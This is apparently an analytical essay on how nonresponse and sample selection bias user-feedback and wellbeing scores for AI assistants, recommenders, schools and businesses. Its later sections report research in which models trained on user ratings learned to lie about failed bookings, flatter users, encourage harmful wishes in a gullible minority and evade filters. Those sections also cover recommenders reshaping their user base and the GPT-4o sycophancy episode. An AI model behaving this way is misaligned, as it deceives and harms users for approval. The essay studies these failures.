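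This null result deserves more weight than the differences among 22 volunteers, but the two studies tested different kinds of triggers. Every schedule in the larger experiment depended on unlocking the phone, which people do all day in every kind of mood. Lathia and colleagues compared triggers tied to more distinct situations, such as the end of a phone call. A developer can probably move a prompt by a few minutes without much effect on the average reported mood. But the larger experiment gives no reason to think that showing a prompt only after a successful conversation would have as little effect.

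Van Berkel and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of experience sampling schedules on response rate and recall accuracy*, compared random, regular and unlock-based prompts in a three-week study of 20 people. They asked about phone use so that they could check the answers against the phone's own logs. Prompts on unlocking brought more answers and more accurate ones. This is compatible with the later, larger experiment, where a delay after unlocking brought more answers, because that experiment compared two kinds of unlock-based prompt, while van Berkel and colleagues compared unlock-based prompts with schedules that ignored phone use. Neither result shows that the schedule with the most answers also gives the most accurate average mood, because there is no log of mood to check the answers against.

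### Choosing moments for a high response rate

Software can also send surveys when a person seems likely to respond. Pejovic, Lathia and colleagues (2015) describe phone apps that use sensors to recognize a person's situation and send a survey when that situation is of interest. The same sensors could be used to find convenient moments. Reiter and Schoedel limited the response history in their model to what was known before each prompt, so that a future study could use the model to predict in real time whether someone will answer.

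Their results also suggest that such a system would send prompts to people who had answered before, and would prefer times when they were at home. In an invented example, a user feels 6.5 out of 10 at home, where she spends 60% of her waking time and answers 85% of prompts. Elsewhere she feels 5 and answers 65%.

| Prompts sent | Response rate | Average answer | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random times | 77% | 5.99 | 5.90 |
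| Only at home | 85% | 6.50 | 5.90 |

The system raises the response rate by 8 percentage points and makes the error more than six times as large. If the user were unhappier at home, the error would be in the opposite direction. In both cases, a team that judged its survey by the response rate would think the survey had improved.

In this small group of volunteers, the delayed sound trigger had the highest average response rate per person (73%), while the immediate sound trigger had the largest share of all prompts answered (92%). Positive mood was 3.56 and negative mood 1.39 with the delayed trigger, compared with 3.25 and 1.73 with the immediate one. A researcher choosing a trigger to maximize response would therefore record a different mood in the same volunteers depending on which measure of response they used.

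### Counting conversations instead of people

The immediate sound trigger has a response rate of 92% if every prompt is weighted equally and 68% if every person is weighted equally. The rates differ because people who received more prompts also answered a larger share of them. The same choice of weighting affects a wellbeing score whenever people receive different numbers of prompts.

Take two users of an assistant that shows a survey after every conversation. Ana has 30 conversations a month and always rates her wellbeing 4. Ben has 3 and always answers 7. Their average wellbeing is 5.5, but the average of their answers is

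(30 × 4 + 3 × 7) / 33 = 4.27

Ana supplies 30 of the 33 answers, so the score mostly describes her, even though both users answer every prompt honestly. A survey that appears in a fixed share of conversations, such as one in ten, would give Ana the same excess weight on average.

An optimizer can exploit this by changing how much people talk to the assistant. If a new version put Ana off and she had 6 conversations instead of 30, the score would rise from 4.27 to 5.0. If it persuaded Ben to have 12 instead of 3, the score would rise to 4.86. Neither user would feel any different. If a product's heaviest users are its happiest, encouraging them to talk even more could also raise the score.

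Averaging each person's answers first, and then averaging across people, brings the score back to 5.5. The per-conversation average is still right for some purposes, such as finding out how people feel after a typical conversation, but a developer who wants to know how users are doing needs to weight each user equally. Equal weighting doesn't correct for people who never answer, and it makes the score depend more on people who answered only once and may have done so on an unusual day.

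### The end of a session or a week later

A question at the end of a session measures how a person feels at that moment. Someone who has just finished a difficult letter to a landlord may feel relieved, and a warm closing from the assistant may raise their answer a little further. Their answer a week later can also be accurate, but it depends on whether the landlord replied, how they have slept and many other things unrelated to the assistant.

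People may not answer even an immediate prompt right away. In Lathia and colleagues' study, people took an average of 21 minutes to respond to the immediate sound trigger and 57 minutes to the delayed one. Reiter and Schoedel counted an answer only if the person opened the questionnaire within 15 minutes. A strict limit keeps answers close to the intended moment but counts late ones as missing.

Memory can distort answers to questions about the session itself, such as "How helpful was this conversation?" According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its final moments, and give little weight to its length. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested this in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), a randomized trial with 682 patients. Doctors briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end for half of the patients, which prolonged the procedure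 but made its last moments less painful. These patients rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the others.

The effect was real, but it was only half a point on a ten-point scale, so most of the judgment depended on other things. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022), a meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues, found that the peak and end correlated at about 0.58 with people's later judgments. The plain average of the whole experience predicted those judgments about as well. The peak-end rule also seems less useful for longer and more varied experiences. In *A test of the peak-end rule with extended autobiographical events* (2008), Kemp, Burt and Furneaux asked students about their happiness during and after a holiday, and found that the peak and end did not predict what the students remembered especially well.

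A pleasant ending could therefore raise the rating of a single conversation without making the rest of it more helpful. The evidence gives less reason to expect the ending to affect how a person remembers three months of using an assistant. The evidence is also about how people judge an experience, so it doesn't show that a good ending improves their wellbeing a week later.

Published advice to app developers favors asking for feedback immediately, particularly at good moments. Apple advises requesting an App Store rating when people are likely to feel satisfied, such as after completing a task or game level, and not interrupting them. Google advises waiting until a person has used an app enough to give useful feedback. This advice is reasonable for store ratings, which developers want from people who know the product and which also serve as advertising, but a wellbeing survey that followed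 it would leave out everyone who gave up early and oversample moments of success.

Some of the stores' other rules would improve a wellbeing survey. Apple shows its rating request to a person at most three times in 365 days, which limits how far heavy users can outnumber light ones. Google bars developers from asking people whether they like the app before showing the rating request. Without that rule, a developer could send happy users to the public rating and unhappy ones to a private feedback form.

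## Ratings from deployed recommenders and AI assistants

Unlike volunteers in experience-sampling studies, users of a commercial product did not sign up to answer surveys, and few of them do. Google and TikTok have published how they handle this nonresponse in recommender systems, which choose the videos or other items each person sees next. Their surveys ask about satisfaction with an item rather than wellbeing, but they come from deployed products with very large numbers of users.

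### Giving more weight to reluctant users

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google recommender that asked users to rate an item they had recently watched or read. Users answered roughly 2% of these surveys. A neural network trained on the answers predicted how satisfied each user would be with other items, and the recommender used the predictions to help decide what to show next. If mostly satisfied people answer, such a network learns too little about what disappoints everyone else.

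The response rate rose with the satisfaction score. However, an unanswered survey has no score, and the researchers don't explain how they assigned unanswered surveys to score levels. They may have used the average or predicted rating for similar cases. If so, the pattern would show that people answer more often about the kinds of items they tend to like, but not that an unusually disappointed user is less likely to answer than a contented one with the same recorded data.

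To correct for the pattern, the researchers used inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer in proportion to one divided by the estimated chance that the person would answer. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of answering counts three times as much as one from someone with a 3% chance. The method removes the bias only if these estimates are accurate.

The team trained one network to make two predictions from the same data about the user, the item and the situation, such as the time of day. One part learned from the answered surveys to predict the rating. The other learned from all the surveys to predict whether the user would answer, and the team used its predictions as weights for the first part. Since about 98% of surveys went unanswered, the team trained the second part on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then rescaled its predictions to the true response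 rate. This worked better than training on the unbalanced data.

People with very low predicted response rates get very large weights, so a few answers can dominate the result. The researchers therefore clipped the weights, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates as limits. If those percentiles were 1% and 3%, for example, every weight would lie between 33 and 100, and an answer from someone with a 0.2% chance of answering would count 100 times instead of 500. Clipping makes the results more stable, but it leaves the correction weakest for the people least likely to answer, who in a wellbeing survey could be the people doing worst.

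In offline tests, the weighted network predicted ratings more accurately than an unweighted one for users who were unlikely to respond, and no less accurately for users who were likely to. But the researchers could check a prediction only if the user had answered, and reluctant users who answer may differ from those who never do.

They then compared the two networks in the live product, dividing users into six groups by response rate. Unsatisfying experiences fell significantly overall. The decrease was much larger among users with low response rates, and unsatisfying experiences rose slightly in the group with the highest rate (2.6% to 4.8%). This is probably because weighting gives frequent responders less influence on the network, so it serves them slightly less well. Christakopoulou and colleagues consider this loss small compared with the gains in the other five groups.

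The live result is encouraging but hard to interpret, for two reasons. The researchers first put users into random buckets and then grouped the buckets by response rate, so some of the difference between groups is due to chance. They also don't define their measure of unsatisfying experience. If it came from survey answers, it had the original problem of missing data.

### The same method at TikTok

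Yu, Wen and colleagues (*USM*, 2024) applied inverse propensity weighting to surveys that appear between videos on TikTok. One survey asked whether users had liked a recent video, and another asked whether a video was suitable for the platform and, if not, why. A separate model predicted who would submit an answer. One of its most important inputs was the number of surveys a person had already submitted. Past answering was also the best predictor in Reiter and Schoedel's phone study. Yu and colleagues report neither the response rate nor whether satisfied users answered more often.

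Weighting helped most with users who were predicted to be least likely to respond. Among answers from the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted likelihood of response, the probability that the model ranked a disliked video above one that was not disliked rose from 0.71 to 0.855. Across all answers, it rose from 0.742 to 0.766. In the same quarter, the unweighted model predicted 74% fewer complaints about sexual content than users made, and the weighted model predicted 46% fewer.

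In a live test, the weighted model reduced the share of survey answers that complained about sexual content by 1.44%. When the researchers also weighted the answers used to measure the result, the reduction was 3.9%, which they take as confirmation that the method works. However, the weights for both training and measurement came from the same model of who submits an answer, so an error in that model could have affected both.

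Complaints made outside the surveys are a more independent check. After TikTok launched the full system, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and clicks on "dislike" by 2.57%. These figures include the effect of other changes to the model, and users choose whether to report a video just as they choose whether to answer a survey.

### Inferring what silent customers thought

Weighting uses the people who answered to represent those who didn't. Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, instead tried to infer each nonrespondent's opinion from what that person had written. They studied a year of chats between Samsung's human support agents and customers who needed help with their phones. Each chat ended with a one-to-five-star survey, which 16.2% of customers answered.

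Of those who answered, 20.3% gave one or two stars, which the researchers counted as dissatisfied. They trained a neural network on the rated chats to recognize dissatisfied customers from the words and the pauses between messages. The network classified 54.5% of the customers who left no rating as dissatisfied.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 20.3% comes from real ratings and the 54.5% from a model that makes mistakes. In tests on rated chats, the model caught 82.5% of dissatisfied customers and, as its published accuracy figures imply, wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. At those error rates, it would have classified about 33% of the raters as dissatisfied, which is still far below 54.5%. If it caught dissatisfied non-raters equally well, the two groups could be equally satisfied only if it wrongly flagged about 47% of the other non-raters.

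An error rate that high is possible, because the model may have been less accurate on unrated chats. Three people read 100 of these chats and judged whether each customer was dissatisfied. The model's agreement with their majority verdict had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.296, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Its accuracy on rated chats corresponds to a kappa of about 0.62. The readers often disagreed with each other, so the lower kappa on unrated chats may partly reflect how hard it is to judge satisfaction from a transcript. Samsung customers who gave no rating were probably less satisfied than those who did, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

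Park and colleagues also found that only 1–3% of customers in India, Canada and the United Kingdom answered the survey, a far smaller share than in the United States, yet the average scores were similar. A team that looked only at the scores would not have noticed how low the response rate was in those countries.

### How often users rate AI assistants

Users of AI assistants give explicit feedback even less often than Samsung's customers did. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The programmers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in about 2% of conversations. The sample excluded anyone who made ten or fewer requests, including people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up. Feedback was rarer still among users of Meta's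 chatbot, who put hearts on about 0.1% of replies.

Response rates can vary greatly with the setting. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 people who had enrolled in a trial of a genomics assistant submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations (86.5%), and the least responsive participant did so for two-thirds of their conversations. The true coverage may have been higher, because the researchers asked for feedback once per completed analysis and one analysis could take several conversations. These participants knew that their feedback was part of the project, just as patients in Newham and Doncaster knew that the questionnaire was part of the session.

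Little is known about which users of consumer assistants leave ratings. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited partly through forums for active users and partly by screening people for whether they had submitted feedback, so these figures describe an engaged group and don't show how it differs from other users. Some respondents who hadn't given feedback said they were satisfied and saw no need to.

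### Do satisfied or dissatisfied users respond more?

That reason for silence is the opposite of the one Park and colleagues inferred for Samsung's customers. It fits the assumption behind Morandi and Viswanathan's Cisco simulation, though they did not test that assumption.

Users' own messages are also more often negative than positive. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify every message that followed a reply from the coding assistant. About 7% of all user messages were negative and 1% were positive. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, the classifier matched their judgment 75% of the time. Nam and colleagues suggest that users often have to point out a problem to get a better reply, but don't have to thank the assistant when a reply is good.

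The share of thumbs-up ratings is not enough to determine whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report that 75.7% of the ratings for Anthropic's assistant Claude in October 2024 were thumbs-up. If users were satisfied with 90% of all conversations, dissatisfied users would have been about three times as likely to leave a rating, but if users were satisfied with only half, satisfied users would have been about three times as likely to leave one.

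| Feedback | How often users gave it | Evidence on who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Google recommender survey | About 2% of surveys | Response rate rises with satisfaction |
| Samsung survey after a support chat | 16.2% of chats | A model infers that non-raters were less satisfied |
| Google coding assistant, thumbs | 0.6% of turns | Direction unknown |
| Google coding assistant, tone of messages | About 8% of messages were positive or negative | Negative messages outnumber positive ones by about 7 to 1 |
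| Claude, thumbs | Rate not reported | About three-quarters positive, which fits either direction |

Differences between products could explain much of the conflict. Someone who dislikes a video can move on to the next one, and a frustrated Samsung customer can close the chat and never return. But a programmer whose code still doesn't run usually has to complain to get the assistant to try again.

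The question also affects who responds. A survey that asks for an overall rating gives satisfied customers an easy way to thank a helpful agent, while users who get a faulty reply have a reason to press the feedback button beneath it if they expect the company to fix the fault.

The effort needed to respond can also reverse the direction of the bias. Writing "that's still wrong" takes almost no effort when the user has to send another message anyway. A survey after the conversation takes extra time and can no longer improve the result, so an annoyed user has little reason to answer it. If the survey also asked unhappy users to explain what went wrong, even fewer of them might finish it. These explanations fit the evidence, but none of the studies varied the product, the question or the effort to test them.

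Dissatisfied users may also leave before a later survey reaches them. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of programmers' messages in one four-week period with whether they used the assistant at all in the next. Those who didn't return had written more negative messages, but the correlation was weak (0.15), and many other things affect whether someone keeps using a tool at work.

A developer could have a language model read the unrated conversations, as Park and colleagues did with their network, but the model may miss problems that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback, and selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the problem. They then asked a strong model which revision was better. For feedback from real conversations,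 it chose the successful revision in only 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions, and in 54% when a small one had.

Those percentages are uncertain, because a model was also used to judge which revisions had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. But the strong model also made many mistakes when the researchers had planted the errors and so knew what was wrong. A model used to review unrated conversations could therefore miss the problems that made users unhappy.

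### Immediate ratings and later regret

Even if every user rated every conversation, immediate ratings could miss harm that appears later. Sharma and colleagues examined this using more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They used a language model to find conversations that could disempower the user, meaning the assistant might lead someone to believe something false, make a moral judgment for them, or take over a personal decision such as what to write to a partner.

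The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in each kind of conversation with the share across all rated conversations.

| What the transcript showed | Share of thumbs-up | Did the label require regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Above average | No |
| User adopted a false belief | Above average | No |
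| User adopted a moral judgment and later disowned it | Well below average | Yes |
| User acted on the assistant's guidance and regretted it | Well below average | Yes |

Users therefore tended to approve of conversations that might harm them, and even of some that apparently had harmed them. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal advice more generously than code. The pattern fits OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode, that user feedback can favor agreeable replies.

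The low ratings in the last two rows are less informative, because the classifier applied those labels only when the user had expressed regret or something similar in the conversation. Someone who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The table mainly compares users who had noticed a problem with users who hadn't, and does not track how the same person's opinion changed over time.

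Suppose Maria asks Claude to write a message to her husband and gives it a thumbs-up, but a week later wishes she had never sent it. Sharma and colleagues could detect her regret if she returned to the same conversation and said so. Her conversation would still count as a success in their data if she told a friend instead. They acknowledge this limit and treat their estimates of actual harm as a lower bound. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, they found regretted actions in 0.018%.

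The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them. Users who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed may be especially keen to press thumbs-up, which would raise the share of positive ratings in the first two rows. Changes in who gives ratings could also affect trends. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated data, especially from about June 2025. One possible explanation, which the researchers suggest and could not rule out, is a composition effect. If better models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would leave ratings about those mistakes, and personal conversations would make up more of the rated data.

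A model trained on such ratings would not necessarily become more disempowering. Developers often train a preference model to predict which reply people would prefer, then use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. The test used 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither reduced the rate of disempowering answers nor raised it substantially, so the preference model favored such answers less than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest.

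### From satisfaction to wellbeing

With enough satisfaction ratings, a developer can learn that a new version makes more mistakes or annoys people. But these ratings don't measure wellbeing, and someone who gives a thumbs-down to unwelcome advice may later benefit from it. Satisfaction can also track how much people use a product. Yu and colleagues report a strong correlation between the share of "like" answers in surveys and TikTok's number of daily users, but this doesn't show whether those users feel better.

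Nonresponse can bias satisfaction and wellbeing surveys in different directions, so weights that correct one could make the bias in the other worse. For example, some users might readily answer a question about the assistant but dismiss one about their lives. If a developer estimated response propensities from satisfaction surveys and used them to weight a wellbeing survey, these users would get a high propensity and therefore a low weight, even though their few wellbeing answers should get a high weight.

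A developer would need response data from a wellbeing question to avoid this mistake. The Google, TikTok, Samsung and Anthropic studies contain none because they measured reactions to a product. OpenAI's 2024 pop-up survey came closer, but its published results do not include a response rate for a wellbeing question. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public descriptions of their feedback channels do not include one either, though another developer may have published such a rate.

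## Experiments and cases in which the party being scored influenced the sample

Experiments with simulated users can show whether a system has learned to change who answers, because the researchers decide how the users react. Ratings from deployed products can't show this, although they can show who answers. Schools and businesses offer a second kind of evidence, because people have judged both by average scores for decades.

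A party can raise its average score without doing better work in three ways. It can exclude people who would lower the average, which is a composition effect. It can choose when people answer. It can also influence their answers, so that the same person in the same state gives a higher score. The earlier split of a score's gain into real change and composition leaves out this third method because it relies on answers being accurate.

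### Language models trained on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and a second language model supplied the users' feedback. The researchers then retrained the first model to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

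The conversations were short, with one or two turns, and came in four kinds.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
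| Questions about politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

In all four settings, the model raised its score by changing its answers. The booking conversations also involved timing, because users rated the assistant before they could find out that they had no ticket. Sometimes the model kept asking for travel details as if the tool had not failed, which may have postponed the bad news until after the rating. But the researchers set the time of the rating, and the model learned only what to say before it.

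At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so they made most users rate sensibly and had only a minority still reward harmful encouragement. The model saw a short description of each user, which portrayed the susceptible ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

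Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to treat everyone else appropriately. It still did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it could detect other differences between the groups.

A model that treated all users alike would have lost ratings from the other 98% by encouraging harm. A model that can tell the two groups apart avoids this loss, so it can gain from exploiting even a very small group. The harm is also hard to find. If the model gave harmful replies to every susceptible user and only to them, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

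### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy-style conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have believed the safeguard had worked. The tests were weak to begin with, since the trained model scored no worse on them than the original model when only 2% of users were susceptible.

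The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly best. Filtering often reduced harm, but in the booking conversations the model being trained stopped lying and started discouraging users from traveling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The filter was worse at recognizing this as harmful than it was with lying.

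This kind of filter works much like a rule for handling missing answers. Three of the four versions discarded vetoed conversations, just as a developer might drop unanswered prompts. These versions therefore did not penalize the model for lying, and it kept learning from the conversations that passed. The fourth version used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do, which is closer to counting a missing answer as zero. In the booking setting, the model in effect learned to keep its conversations in the sample that counted, although it did this by changing its own behavior rather than by silencing users.

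Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, so a developer looking for a stated plan to win ratings would rarely have found one.

These results depend on simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that they could still apply if real people don't closely resemble those users, as long as a small minority sometimes reward harmful replies. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human raters about whether answers were correct. That supports the idea that models can learn to influence the ratings people give, but the raters were evaluating factual and coding answers, not reporting how they felt.

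Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently, which is part of what it would need to discourage unhappy people from answering. They did not simulate users who leave, or who stop rating because the assistant has upset them, so their experiment couldn't show exclusion.

A direct test would use simulated users whose chance of rating or returning depended on how the assistant had treated them. Researchers would train the model only on the ratings received, then compare their average with the average if every user had responded. A gap that widened during training would show that the model was benefiting from nonresponse.

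### Learners that changed who used a service

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated users who leave. Their toy news service had several types of user, each with its own interests. At every step a user arrived, a recommender chose which kind of article to put at the top, and the user clicked on something. More users of that type came back if they liked the top article, and fewer came back if they didn't. Seeing an article also made users more interested in similar ones.

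The researchers scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted users' clicks. It could raise that score by predicting better, by losing users who were hard to predict (exclusion), or by making their interests more predictable (changing the answer).

The experiment compared ordinary training with population-based training, in which 20 recommenders learn side by side. After every ten steps, copies of the most accurate fifth replaced the least accurate fifth, with slight changes to each copy's learning settings. A company does something similar when it runs several versions of an assistant and keeps those with the best monthly scores.

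Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, but it also changed the user base faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those from population-based training had changed the user base more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. After a few hundred steps, nearly all remaining users were typically of one type.

Krueger and colleagues built both kinds of change into the simulation, and some users would have left under ordinary training too. The experiment shows that selection between versions can increase the effect without any change to the score. However, the score measured accuracy, and users who are easier to predict are not necessarily happier.

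A simpler test shows why the selection step matters. An agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and earned it one point at the next step. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated, and under ordinary training it almost never did. With population-based training and a large population, agents often cooperated, because the selection step favored agents that had collected the delayed points.

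A team that picks the assistant with the best monthly average could likewise reward departures that reinforcement learning on single conversations ignores.

A selection step isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also trained agents to consider only the immediate reward, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action earns. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, which made cooperation appear to earn more than it did.

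The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that if a recommender drove away difficult users, its replacement would get the benefit. Rotation worked well in the simple tests, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting with a small population. It did not work well in the news service. A developer who rotated versions of an assistant among groups of users couldn't assume that this had solved the problem.

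### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 involved real users. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later post described thumbs ratings as only one of several additions to the update, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more prone to flattery.

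OpenAI therefore describes thumbs ratings as a contributing cause and doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes. Its account concerns what users reward and doesn't show a change in who answered. The same people may have been rating replies as before and preferred the flattering ones.

Flattery may also have made pleased users more likely to press a button, or driven away people who disliked it. A rise in the share of thumbs-up ratings would fit both explanations, so to tell them apart OpenAI would need to compare how many users gave ratings under the old and new versions, and how those users had rated earlier replies.

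OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would help discourage replies that please people at first but disappoint them later. But if the company measures long-term satisfaction only among people who still use ChatGPT, waiting longer to measure it gives dissatisfied users more time to leave and go uncounted. Losing those users could then raise the score more than it would with a shorter wait.

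### Schools with test scores at stake

Schools provide much stronger evidence of exclusion. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many US states and districts began to reward or penalize schools according to their pupils' test results. A school could raise its average by teaching better or by keeping its weakest pupils from taking the test.

Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) describes how the economist David Figlio examined whether Florida schools used suspensions to keep low-scoring pupils out of tests. He used records of 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years. In each incident the school suspended two pupils, and in 60% of incidents one received a longer punishment. Comparing two pupils from the same incident removes most differences between schools and between kinds of misbehavior.

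Schools punished low-performing pupils more harshly than high-performing ones throughout the year, and the gap grew substantially around the time of the tests. Low performers may have had worse disciplinary records, which could explain a constant gap but not easily one that widened just when a longer suspension could keep a pupil away from the test.

Florida's education department replied that excluding weak pupils would no longer help schools, because the state had based rewards on improvement since 2002. Rewarding improvement removes the reason to exclude a pupil just for scoring low. But if improvement means the average gain per pupil, a school can still benefit by excluding pupils who are falling behind. If nine pupils gain 5 points and one loses 10, the average gain is 3.5, and excluding the tenth pupil raises it to 5. The school would have to predict who will decline, which is harder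 than knowing who scored badly last year. A developer who scored an assistant on changes in users' wellbeing would leave a similar incentive to exclude users whose wellbeing is declining.

Schools in Chicago used all three routes. In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met the national norm in reading, and staff at schools that failed to improve could lose their jobs. The city also required pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade to pass a test before moving up. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used individual pupils' records to look for sudden breaks from earlier trends. He allowed for changes in pupils' backgrounds and previous results, so that an influx of stronger pupils would not look like better teaching.

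Math and reading scores rose sharply, by more than earlier trends predicted and by more than in other large Midwestern cities. Over the same period, schools placed substantially more pupils in special education or otherwise excluded them from testing. They also made more pupils repeat grades in which the new promotion rule did not apply. A pupil who repeats second grade is a year older when taking the third-grade test. Holding pupils back therefore let schools choose when pupils were tested, although some teachers may have believed the extra year would help.

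Jacob nevertheless attributes most of the gain to changes in pupils' answers. Pupils improved mainly in the skills that the city's test emphasized, such as computation, and hardly at all in estimation or multi-step problems. In reading, they improved most on questions near the end of the test, which suggests that they were trying harder. Scores on a separate state test that carried no consequences showed no comparable jump. Cheating also increased, but Jacob cites his own work with Steven Levitt, which found that it explained an extremely small part of the gains.

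The extra effort and computation skills behind these gains have some value, but a parent would have been wrong to take the rise as a general improvement in math. The Chicago results also suggest that a developer should check for changed answers as well as missing people, because changed answers can account for most of a score's rise even while more people are being excluded.

### What happened when Texas counted more pupils

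Jacob cites two studies, by Cullen and Reback and by Figlio and Getzler, in which schools under similar pressure classified more pupils as having special needs or limited English. This removed those pupils from the group whose tests counted. Schools can exclude pupils this way without suspending them, and the reclassification may look like extra help.

Texas later required schools to count pupils in special education. A draft paper by Choi uses records of Texas public school pupils from 1994 to 2019 to compare how outcomes changed for pupils the rule affected and for other pupils. Schools responded to the rule by exempting more special education pupils from the test, particularly those with low past scores, which left them out of the sample. Pupils the rule affected were later less likely to finish high school or have a job.

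Pupils can also disappear from the school altogether, which is the closest parallel to attrition from an app. *Accountability Texas-style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) found that sharp rises in the number of ninth-graders who repeated the year or vanished from the records were associated with higher tenth-grade scores. This association doesn't establish that schools pushed pupils out to raise the average. The study also found that, in elementary schools, low-achieving pupils were more likely to miss the high-stakes test, and that the gains on it did not appear on a low-stakes one.

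Pressure also led to real improvement at some schools. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that pupils at Texas schools in danger of a failing grade later graduated from college more often and earned more at age 25. Better schools trying to win official recognition seem to have responded mainly by exempting low scorers, who later completed college less often and earned less. A rise in the average score would not have shown whether the scoring system had helped or harmed pupils, and it took years of further records to find out.

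### Businesses that choose their reviewers

A business can raise its average rating by asking only satisfied customers for reviews. Suppose 700 of its 1,000 customers would give five stars and 300 would give two. If it invites everyone and 10% respond, the average is 4.1. If it invites only the satisfied customers, and 2% of the others write a review without an invitation, the average rises to about 4.8, even though every review is honest and the service is no better.

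The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans fake reviews, payment for positive or negative reviews, and some ways of suppressing criticism. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations.

The rule does not specifically prohibit selective invitations. In answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff say that asking only customers who seem happy, or offering a reward for a review the business merely expects to be positive, could still violate the FTC Act, the broader law against unfair and deceptive practices. Google is stricter about selective invitations and bans apps from asking users for their opinion before showing a rating request.

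The rule is stricter about influencing what customers say. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives a discount available only for five-star reviews as an example of an illegal incentive. FTC staff say that offering a $5 coupon to customers who "tell us how much you loved your visit" would also break the rule, because it implies that the review must be positive.

A business can also exclude reviews after customers have written them. Kelley Drye's *FTC Finalizes Rule on “Fake Reviews”*, a law firm's summary, explains that a company may not claim the reviews on its website represent most or all of those it received if it hides others because they are negative. WilmerHale's *FTC Finalizes Rule Banning Fake Reviews* (2024) mentions a case the FTC brought in 2022, before the rule, against an online fashion store that had allegedly misrepresented its reviews as the views of every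 customer who submitted one.

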